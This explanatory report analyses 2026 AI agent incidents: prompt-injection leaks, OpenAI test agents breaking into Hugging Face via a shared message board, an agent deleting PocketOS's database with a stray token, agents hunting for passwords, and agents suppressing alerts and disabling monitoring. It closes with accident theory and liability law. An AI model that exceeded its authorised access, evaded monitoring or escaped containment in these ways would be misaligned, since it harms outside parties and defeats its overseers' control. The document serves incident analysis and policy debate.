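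Permission prompts are badly suited to this problem because each one covers only a single action or connection. To see the danger, the bookkeeper would have to remember every earlier permission and work out what each new one adds. The phrase "read-only" makes this harder because it sounds safe, when the risk is that somebody else will read the data too.

It is hard to measure how often such leaks happen. Zhong and colleagues found that hidden instructions played a role in 21 of their 290 reports. But public reports probably understate the problem, because users are less likely to notice a copied password than a lost file. In 8% of the reports where the user's awareness was known, the person affected hadn't noticed, and security researchers had usually reported those cases.

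Models also differ a lot in how well they resist attacks. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 attacks ten times each on several models. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's newest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The sponsor's own models did best, and the test left out some of the protections in both companies' products, so the size of the gap may differ in normal use.

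Even if each hostile message has only a 0.09% chance of succeeding, there is a 59% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed. Most bookkeepers will never receive that many, but a company that lets an agent answer its public email address might.

### What developers disclose

A customer who wanted to compare agents on safety would have trouble finding the information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, chosen from 95 candidates for their abilities, influence and public availability. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

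They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model it runs on.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found that developers wrote much more about what their agents could do than about how they managed the risks. The two editions used different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure is improving. Developers may also have run tests that they didn't document publicly. The newer edition covers disclosures as of the end of 2025, and some companies may have published more since.

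Four agents that could act by themselves had no documented way to stop them, and two of the five browser agents gave the user no easy way to step in once the agent had started. Many of the platforms on which businesses build their own agents leave safety settings to the customer, who can't see how the model works, while the platform's provider can't see everything the customer will connect to the agent.

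A harmless product can also become powerful without looking any different. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's agent answers questions and acts on websites in the same chat window, so a user may not expect a request to have real consequences. The agent does ask for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

Outsiders can't easily see how many agents are in use, either. Only seven of the 30 have stable, published details that let a website recognise them, and six appear to websites as ordinary web browsers.

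### Are these just ordinary software accidents?

Most of what agents do is harmless. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its service. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, that a person was involved in some way in 73%, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. People deleted live databases long before AI, and the accidents above have familiar causes, such as excessive permissions and backups kept in the wrong place.

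The first part of this objection is largely right. But 0.8% of that sample is still about 8,000 actions, and the sample is a small part of all use. Customers probably wanted most of those actions, such as an email to a client. Anthropic warns that the averages can hide a few risky uses, and that it can't see everything its customers have built. An AI classified the actions, and some of the riskiest were probably tests.

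Some accidents cause serious losses. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40% and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. These percentages cover only reported accidents, so they don't measure how likely an accident is.

The second part, that these are ordinary accidents, is only partly right. Zhong and colleagues traced 218 of the 290 reports at least partly to the software around the model, 168 to the model itself and 105 to the way users reviewed or approved actions. Many reports had more than one cause, so asking whether the AI or the user was to blame, as in the argument at Amazon, is often a false choice.

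Agents also fail in ways that conventional programs usually don't. In one example adapted from Anthropic's log of mishaps among its own staff, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to somebody else. A conventional program that couldn't identify the job would normally have stopped with an error message. In another example, an agent that couldn't log in started searching settings and files for other passwords.

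AI agents make forgotten access tokens more dangerous. A token with too many permissions can sit in a file for years without causing trouble, because the company's programs never look for it and its staff have no reason to use it. An agent that can read the file may use the token to get around an obstacle. The PocketOS token was an ordinary security mistake, but an agent used it during a routine task and deleted a database.

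So far, programmers have done much of the experimenting, with software development making up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample. Many programmers keep earlier versions of their work, which makes some accidents easy to undo. Anthropic expects agents to spread further into fields where mistakes do more harm, such as finance and medicine. A bookkeeper may have no earlier version of a folder of invoices, and can't use a backup to reverse a payment to the wrong supplier.

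## Was it carelessness, or the way labs work?

Experts disagree about why the incidents of 2026 happened. Many security professionals think the AI labs skipped basic precautions. OpenAI and others put more emphasis on the AI's abilities. They argue that capable agents will find any gap people leave, so punishing whoever left it won't solve the problem. Some people suspect that the labs exaggerated the incidents to make their models look impressive. These explanations can all be partly true, and each fits some incidents much better than others.

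### Did the labs skip basic security?

In October, the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen security professionals about the incidents. According to *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, they saw the incidents as a failure to use containment methods that have been standard since the 1990s. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a badly configured sandbox rather than clever agents. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND complained that the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". The interviewees also thought that the labs treat security as part of AI safety, consider themselves the experts in that field, and so ignore people who have built sandboxes for decades.

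The day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) quoted Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, who wrote that an open-weights model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could carry out the same attack in most networks. Ptacek thought people were surprised only because they assumed that OpenAI "has sounder sandboxes". In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, called the incident "just carelessness on the part of the engineers". He compared the model to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs to the park because somebody left the garden gate open.

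People are careless only if they could have foreseen the need for a check, and the critics have good evidence that they could. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that the security company Horizon3.ai had a similar accident in 2019. A co-founder was running an early agent on his home network when it logged in to a device with a default password, got past a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other people's systems. At another security company, Armadin, an agent in a basic capture-the-flag exercise tried to break out of the machine that hosted it. But Armadin co-founder Evan Peña said that his team "had to learn" to add limits and rules. So the security industry knew of the danger, though some specialists had also discovered it by accident.

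The criticism fits Irregular's tests best. According to IBM, Irregular said the Meta incident involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, also notes that Anthropic's prompts never listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack, although human security testers normally agree on this in writing before they start.

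Lee's explanation is too simple for the Hugging Face break-in. The agents used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, and nobody can put an unknown flaw on a checklist. Epoch AI still thought that expert opinion and earlier test results gave good reason to expect that models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI had also neglected some familiar precautions. Many of its agents shared one set of credentials for the internal software service, and the company removed those credentials from new work only after agents had taken over the service. Least privilege is meant to limit the damage from unknown flaws like these.

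In AISI's case, the sandbox worked. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) argues that the agents could do more than AISI meant to authorize. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, since AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose.

Hermes concludes that containment is "a solved problem". Disconnecting a computer is, but some experts quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) argue that sealing models off may make them harder to understand. Specialists also disagree about whether a sandbox is enough, a dispute the cryptographer Green (2026) assesses at length in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

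### Would the agents have found a gap anyway?

OpenAI draws a different lesson from its own incident, warning in its technical report that a group of agents may find a single wrong setting in an otherwise perfect system and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". SC Media reported that Hanson, a speaker at the Black Hat security conference, went further and argued that the escapes showed that trying to cage agents at all is futile. Robert Costello, an executive at the technology company Merlin Group, takes a more practical view in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. He expects the leading labs to design systems that "assume human error".

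This way of thinking has a long history in aviation and software, where many organisations hold "blameless" reviews. An engineer who expects punishment has a reason to hide a mistake, and then the next engineer repeats it. So the reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why the system allowed an ordinary mistake to do so much harm. OpenAI's technical report is much like these reviews. It names no employees, attributes decisions to "on-call response staff" or "leaders", and proposes new controls and procedures.

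Reviews like this are good for learning, and blaming the person on call on 27 June would have taught OpenAI very little. But the claim that agents will find any gap is too strong. Most models in Irregular's tests never attacked an outsider, even when they could have, and five of the seven models in AISI's test took no unauthorised action. People can also find the gap first, or at least notice when an agent does. Wallach gives the example of the French company Mistral, which disclosed in October that it had cut off its Large 4 model after the model tried to operate outside its test environment.

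OpenAI also describes the break-in as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that led other agents astray. None of these should have been much of a surprise:

- The makers of ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible.
- OpenAI had deliberately trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents.
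- It had let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.
- Staff had already seen the message board.

Each of these was known to somebody at OpenAI or in the published research, but apparently nobody had considered them together.

A fairly easy precaution might have helped a lot. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its own products, which tell a model to stay within bounds. In some cases, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls part of this work preliminary, and using a product's instructions might also lower the hacking score the test is meant to measure. Still, the company could have run the comparison before July.

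If anything, a lab that believes agents will find any gap is less excusable for leaving one, because it had more reason to check.

### Were the incidents exaggerated for publicity?

In TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed Anthropic's July disclosure as "quite an unimpressive marketing move". He thought Anthropic wanted some of the attention OpenAI had received. Snehal Antani, chief executive of Horizon3.ai, told Axios that the labs' "fear-mongering" was causing "a collective eye roll" among security professionals. James Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that the disclosures could "certainly" be a kind of humblebrag. He described a cynical view in the security community that models had escaped before, and that the labs were publicising the escapes now so they could later claim to have reached artificial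 general intelligence.

None of them denies that the break-ins happened. Kolochenko questions Anthropic's motive and Antani objects to the tone. Mickens found the incidents "quite concerning" and praised the companies for publishing reports. Buckley points out that labs gain from looking both extraordinarily capable and serious about safety, but says this "doesn't make the findings untrue".

The complaint about tone has some merit. OpenAI first called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* found this rather grand for software following instructions. If Ptacek is right that an older model could have carried out the attack, the phrase overstates what OpenAI's models can do and draws attention away from the weakness of its sandbox. Kolochenko's other claim, that new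 models are "getting dumber", is hard to reconcile with an attack that used several unknown flaws.

Publicity is a poor explanation for the year as a whole, though. Outsiders were the first to reveal most of the incidents at OpenAI, and Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper asked. A company that wanted the attention would have been unlikely to wait. The incidents were also expensive. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. And Anthropic agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who could share confidential information, a risk it would have been unlikely to take if it had invented or inflated the story.

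The cynics were right that agents had been causing trouble on outside websites in May and that the public learned of it only in the autumn. But months of silence about an incident suggest that a company was unaware of it or embarrassed by it, and neither would help the company advertise.

### How ordinary organisations have accidents

Sociologists and psychologists studied similar disasters long before AI and found that careful, well-meaning people often contribute to them. Three of their theories are useful here.

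**Normal accidents.** In some systems, the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and one failure leads quickly to the next. Small faults in these systems will sometimes combine into a disaster even if everyone does their job. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

OpenAI's agents turned a software service into a message board, which is a good example of an unforeseen interaction. But Perrow's theory also requires events to move too fast for people to step in. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting of the message board and the attack, so the accident looks less inevitable than Perrow's cases.

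The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes made on the day of the accident, but Reason was more interested in "latent" ones that designers and managers created long before.

Suppose a test has three defences, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of:

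0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

If a single mistaken belief disables all three defences 1% of the time, and each still fails 5% of the time overall, the chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 100. That is about 80 times higher than if they failed independently. In Anthropic's case, the mistaken belief that the tests were offline weakened three seemingly separate defences. It shaped the prompt, made live monitoring seem unnecessary and helped decide which transcripts the company searched first.

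Reason's picture needs a change for AI agents. In most accidents the hazard passes through the holes by chance, but an agent stuck on an impossible task may try thousands of routes until one works. This is the most useful part of OpenAI's argument, because it means small holes matter more than they used to.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term **normalisation of deviance** in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, though the design allowed for no such damage. The shuttles came back safely, so NASA gradually accepted more and more damage as normal. Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at NASA weren't knowingly breaking rules. Each exception that caused no harm became part of the standard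 they used to judge the next one.

AISI's open internet connection fits this pattern well, since years of uneventful tests made it seem routine. The same pattern may also explain why staff at OpenAI, who saw models cheat all the time, didn't treat the message board as an emergency. The evidence for this second case is weaker, because no outsider has published an investigation of what the staff were thinking.

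Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied this kind of research to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, three years before the incidents. They list organisational failure as a source of danger alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI that escapes human control. They argue that the Three Mile Island and *Challenger* disasters happened even though engineers understood reactors and rockets far better than anyone understands AI. They also describe an accident at OpenAI, where researchers reversed a sign in the code by mistake while training a model to be pleasant. The model learned to produce the most offensive text it could, and nobody stopped the training until morning.

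They recommend several overlapping defences, including attempts by outsiders to break the system, monitoring for odd behaviour and a culture in which staff question what they are told. OpenAI had some of each in 2026, which shows that such defences guarantee little if the people running them don't share what they find.

### The anthrax that was supposed to be dead

On 5 June 2014, a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared samples from eight dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax. The laboratory was testing whether a machine could identify anthrax faster than the usual methods. The machine was in a less secure laboratory, so the scientist first had to kill the bacteria.

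The CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) explains what went wrong:

1. The scientist treated the bacteria with chemicals for ten minutes, then put a little of each sample on a plate where any survivors would grow.
2. After 24 hours, nothing had grown. Staff took the rest of the samples, which had been in the chemicals the whole time, to laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax.
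3. The scientist would normally have destroyed the plates at that point, but the door of the sterilising machine wouldn't open, so the plates went back into the incubator.
4. On 13 June, eight days after the experiment, somebody noticed bacteria growing on the anthrax plate.

The CDC at first estimated that about 75 staff might have been exposed, but nobody fell ill. Later experiments showed that the chemicals killed the active bacteria but not all the spores, the tough, dormant form in which anthrax survives. But the samples that left the laboratory had spent much longer in the chemicals than the material on the plate, so the CDC thought it very unlikely that anybody had been exposed to live anthrax.

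The CDC concluded that the main cause was the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed and approved. It also found that the scientist had used an unapproved method of sterilisation, that staff had moved material without confirming it was dead, and that they didn't know the published research well enough. The laboratory had no standard procedure for all such transfers, and it had used a dangerous strain of anthrax when a harmless one would have done. It had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out anthrax material that it believed was inactive and the recipients found live bacteria in it.

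Much of this resembles the AI incidents. Staff acted on a belief they could have checked, just as Anthropic did when it believed its tests were offline. They ran a test but read the result too early. Testers who watched Mythos 5 for only a hundred actions would have made the same mistake, because its reasoning got much worse later in the run. The discovery depended on a jammed door, and OpenAI's discovery depended on the agents attacking OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's.

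An AI lab can also use a rough equivalent of the harmless strain. Before it loads a model that can break into companies, it can rehearse the exercise with an ordinary program that tries every connection. This wouldn't find every route that a strong model might, but it would find a connection that had been left open.

But the comparison fails in more important ways. A model might try to escape or behave differently when watched, and anthrax does neither. If the scientist had waited a few more days, the plate would have shown the correct result, whereas a longer test of a model may only show more precisely how it behaves in tests. Biologists had also known for more than a century that anthrax spores are hard to kill, while nobody had that kind of knowledge about a model that was a few weeks old.

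Most importantly, the CDC could kill the bacteria and still learn what it wanted from them. A developer that wants to measure how well a model can hack has to test it with that dangerous ability intact. Confinement therefore matters more than it did in Atlanta, where killing the samples properly would have been enough.

After the accident, the CDC stopped all its high-security laboratories from sending out biological material until they had better procedures. So it treated the accident as a failure of the organisation, but the head of the anthrax laboratory still resigned.

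### Which check would have exposed the mistake?

The table looks for a cheap, foreseeable check in three incidents from safety tests and one from ordinary use. The costs are rough estimates.

| Incident | What people believed | Check that would have exposed the error | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the same name as its target | The exercise was offline | Load a public web page from inside the exercise | Under five minutes |
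| OpenAI restarts its hacking tests on 7 July | Repairing the software service had solved the problem | Read a sample of the agents' messages and ask whether the same models would do it again | A few more days without tests |
| AISI gives new models open internet access | A risk accepted for weaker models was still acceptable | Reassess the risk for each new model, starting with a short run that somebody watches | A few days of staff time |
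| An agent deletes PocketOS's database | The agent had no way to delete live data | Look for access tokens within the agent's reach and find out what they allow | An hour or two |

"Careless" fits the Opus 4.7 incident best. The check would have taken almost no effort, and both companies had an obvious reason to do it because they were about to run attack software. The word is too harsh for the Mythos 5 incident, even though the same companies ran that test, because the same check might not have revealed the connection.

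The unknown flaws at OpenAI weren't the result of anyone's carelessness, but restarting the tests on 7 July is much harder to defend. Still, it is hard to call any one person careless, because the leaders who allowed the restart didn't know what the responders had learned on 27 June. Only someone who knew what both groups knew would have thought the check necessary, and OpenAI hadn't made it anyone's job to know both. If anyone was careless, it was the company, and particularly the people who decided how warnings would be passed on within it.

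AISI made a deliberate decision and then let it go out of date, which is closer to Vaughan's story than to Buckley's open gate. Reassessing the risk would have taken little work compared with the test itself. AISI's failure to monitor the runs is harder to excuse, because they needed a person or a program watching them no matter how capable the newest model was.

The PocketOS accident is the hardest to judge. Someone looking for the token would have found it quickly, but a small company has many files and settings that could cause trouble, and its staff had no particular reason to suspect this one. Keeping a copy of the database somewhere else would have been a more obvious precaution, which programmers have recommended since long before AI.

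## Who is responsible when nobody knew?

Nobody has shown that anyone at the AI labs wanted their models to break into strangers' computers, so a conviction for hacking is unlikely. But a company can still be required to pay for damage it didn't intend, change its practices or report what happened.

### Why hacking laws fit badly

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. Under some of its provisions the damage can be accidental, but the access has to be intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires prosecutors to show that a person meant to gain access and knew they had no permission.

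Legislators wrote both laws with human intruders in mind. When Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, the people running the exercise thought it was offline, so they didn't intend to access anyone's computer. The model had written that the company was real, but a court can't convict a model, and the model's reasoning doesn't show what the staff knew.

Ignorance is not always a defence. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A tester who suspected that a machine was online and chose not to check could be treated as having known, while one who never thought about it probably wouldn't be.

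In a company, the knowledge may also be spread among many people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. Other courts have been reluctant to go that far. Under the Bank of New England approach, OpenAI would have known about its agents' message board when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, because responders had found the board ten days earlier. But knowing about the board falls far short of intending to attack Hugging Face.

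### What a reasonable developer would check

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. They don't have to prove intent. A developer may lose because they didn't know that a machine was online, if a reasonable developer would have found out.

A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank, and the employee who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner had to take a precaution if:

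*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. This is the same comparison as for stopping a suspicious run, except that *L* has to include harm to strangers.

Suppose a lab is about to run 1,000 hacking exercises in one environment. All the numbers are invented:

- There is a 1% chance that somebody has left the environment online.
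- If it is online, there is a 20% chance that a model attacks an outsider, causing $1 million of harm.
- The expected harm is therefore 0.01 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $2,000.

An engineer can check for an open internet connection by trying to load a public web page from inside the exercise. This takes five minutes, which costs $10 at $120 an hour. Suppose the check finds half of all open connections and misses the rest because models can reach them only through machines they take over. It would then prevent $1,000 of expected harm for $10, so a lab that skips it is clearly negligent.

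The quick check leaves only $1,000 of expected harm. Checking every machine that a model might take over would catch what the quick check misses, but it takes two working days and costs $1,920, which is more than the harm it would prevent, so the lab doesn't have to do it.

If another lab then announced that its models had attacked strangers in a similar test, a reasonable developer would raise the 20% estimate, perhaps to 60%.

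| | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the environment is online | 1% | 1% |
| Estimated chance of an attack if it is | 20% | 60% |
| Expected harm with no check | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected harm left after the quick check | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of the full check | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| Does the lab have to do the full check? | No | Yes |

After the announcement, the lab has a greater duty because it has better information, even though the models are no more dangerous than before. Real courts seldom have numbers this neat, and judges and juries rely mostly on judgement, but they make the same kind of comparison.

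In English law, whether an accident counts as negligence can depend on what was known when it happened. In 1947, two hospital patients were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which was thought to have seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody knew then that this could happen, and in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal found no negligence. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," Lord Denning said, but he added that a hospital would be negligent if it continued the practice after the danger became known.

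For AI labs, the equivalent public warning came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A lab that has an accident in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. For earlier accidents, a court would also look at what each company had learned privately. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board in late May, about a month before the incident responders found it.

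### California's case against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither is a hacking law.

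The state alleges that:

- OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, but removed safeguards while training and testing them.
- It told the public that it ran these tests under strict control, which was misleading.
- It ignored or missed signs that agents had got out in the weeks before the attack, which was therefore "entirely foreseeable".
- It has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
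- It has obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state treats OpenAI's ignorance of the attack while it was happening as evidence of poor monitoring. Its claim about misleading statements could succeed even if nobody could have foreseen how the agents would get out, because it concerns what OpenAI told people about its precautions. For claims under this law, California courts don't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone.

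California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, which could make the total far larger. The court orders would probably still matter more than the money.

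OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Other labs had similar incidents, though none has disclosed an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face. Conduct can be unreasonable even if it is common in an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied radios. California hasn't sued for negligence, but a victim who did would probably make the same argument against OpenAI.

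California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that "OpenAI is responsible" and rejected any suggestion that the agents were to blame (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He added that whoever builds and runs such systems must answer for the results. The state still has to prove its allegations in court.

### Questions from other governments

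Bonta had opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A group of Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's also told OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the July attack, Forkast reported. The group included 15 states, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). Such a demand makes deleting records much riskier for a company, though it doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a law.

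Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission was also reported to be stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about what its models had done. That number isn't comparable with the 80 incidents, since one incident can affect several organisations.

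After the Medicare case, Australia's parliament called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions in public at an inquiry on AI, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear, as Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

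OpenAI's Kwon apologised to the committee, saying that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that this "should not have happened", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The lack of any direction from staff would help the defence in a hacking trial, but Kwon presented it as something to apologise for. OpenAI also admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched its transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

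### Did anyone have to report the incidents?

Under a California law, SB 53, developers of advanced AI have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". If people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the deadline is 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025).

The state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is because loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for that at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Before passing the bill, the California Legislature narrowed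 some categories to incidents that result in harm.

A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt. The closest match is probably OpenAI's discovery, which Boone mentions, that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

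OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the false visa applications, the messages on public wikis or the pressure that Mythos 5 put on a software maintainer. An incident in a test that AISI runs might also go unreported, because SB 53 puts its duties on developers.

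SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Breaking such a promise can violate the law even if no model harms anyone.

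In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to this list and generally gives developers five days to report one.

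It is less clear whether this covers a model being tested. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but under the Commission's guidance, the duties for the most capable models start during training. Tests of a model already on sale are therefore likely to be covered, but an experimental model that its developer never plans to sell, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, may not be. Kwon and Casper had warned about a similar gap.

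Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill the gap either, because they mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. New York and Illinois have passed their own incident-reporting laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

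### Lab, contractor, host and user

Several parties can be negligent at once, and courts can divide the cost between them. Suppose a mistake by the contractor Irregular and a lab's false prompt together cause $1 million of harm to a company with weak security. A court might put 60% of the fault on Irregular, 30% on the lab and 10% on the company, which would then receive $900,000. In places where each defendant is liable for the full award, the lab would have to pay all $900,000 if Irregular went bankrupt.

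The lab and the contractor can agree in advance who will pay, but that agreement doesn't bind anyone who didn't sign it. Companies usually aren't liable for an independent contractor's negligence. US courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work, and a hacking test with the safeguards switched off might well qualify.

A hosting company is usually responsible for what it promised its customers. PocketOS could argue that Railway should have asked for confirmation before deleting a live database, and Railway could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. Their contract may matter more than either argument, because hosting contracts often limit what a provider has to pay.

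Users can't easily pass responsibility to their agents. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper whose agent pays the wrong supplier would have to answer to the firm, even if the developer was partly at fault.

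Dividing the blame fairly takes evidence, and the developer often has most of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers, and companies that use agents, keep activity logs, documentation and details of the agents' tools, and give them to investigators on request. Without this information, a victim may be able to prove that an agent broke into their system but not that anyone was careless.

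### Should labs pay even if they were careful?

Strict liability avoids this problem, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir above some old mine shafts. The contractors failed to seal the shafts, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner hadn't known about the shafts, but he still had to pay. Many courts now apply a similar rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Florida has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT for both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

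The main argument for strict liability is that it rewards care that courts can't observe. A judge can find out whether a lab loaded a web page before a test, but not how hard its staff thought about an odd result. A judge is also unlikely to ask whether the lab needed to run so many tests. In the example above, each batch of exercises leaves $1,000 of expected harm after the quick check. If one more batch is worth $600 to a lab liable only for negligence, the lab will run it, because it has taken the required care and won't have to pay for an accident. Under strict liability, it would cancel the batch or find a cheaper way to make it safer.

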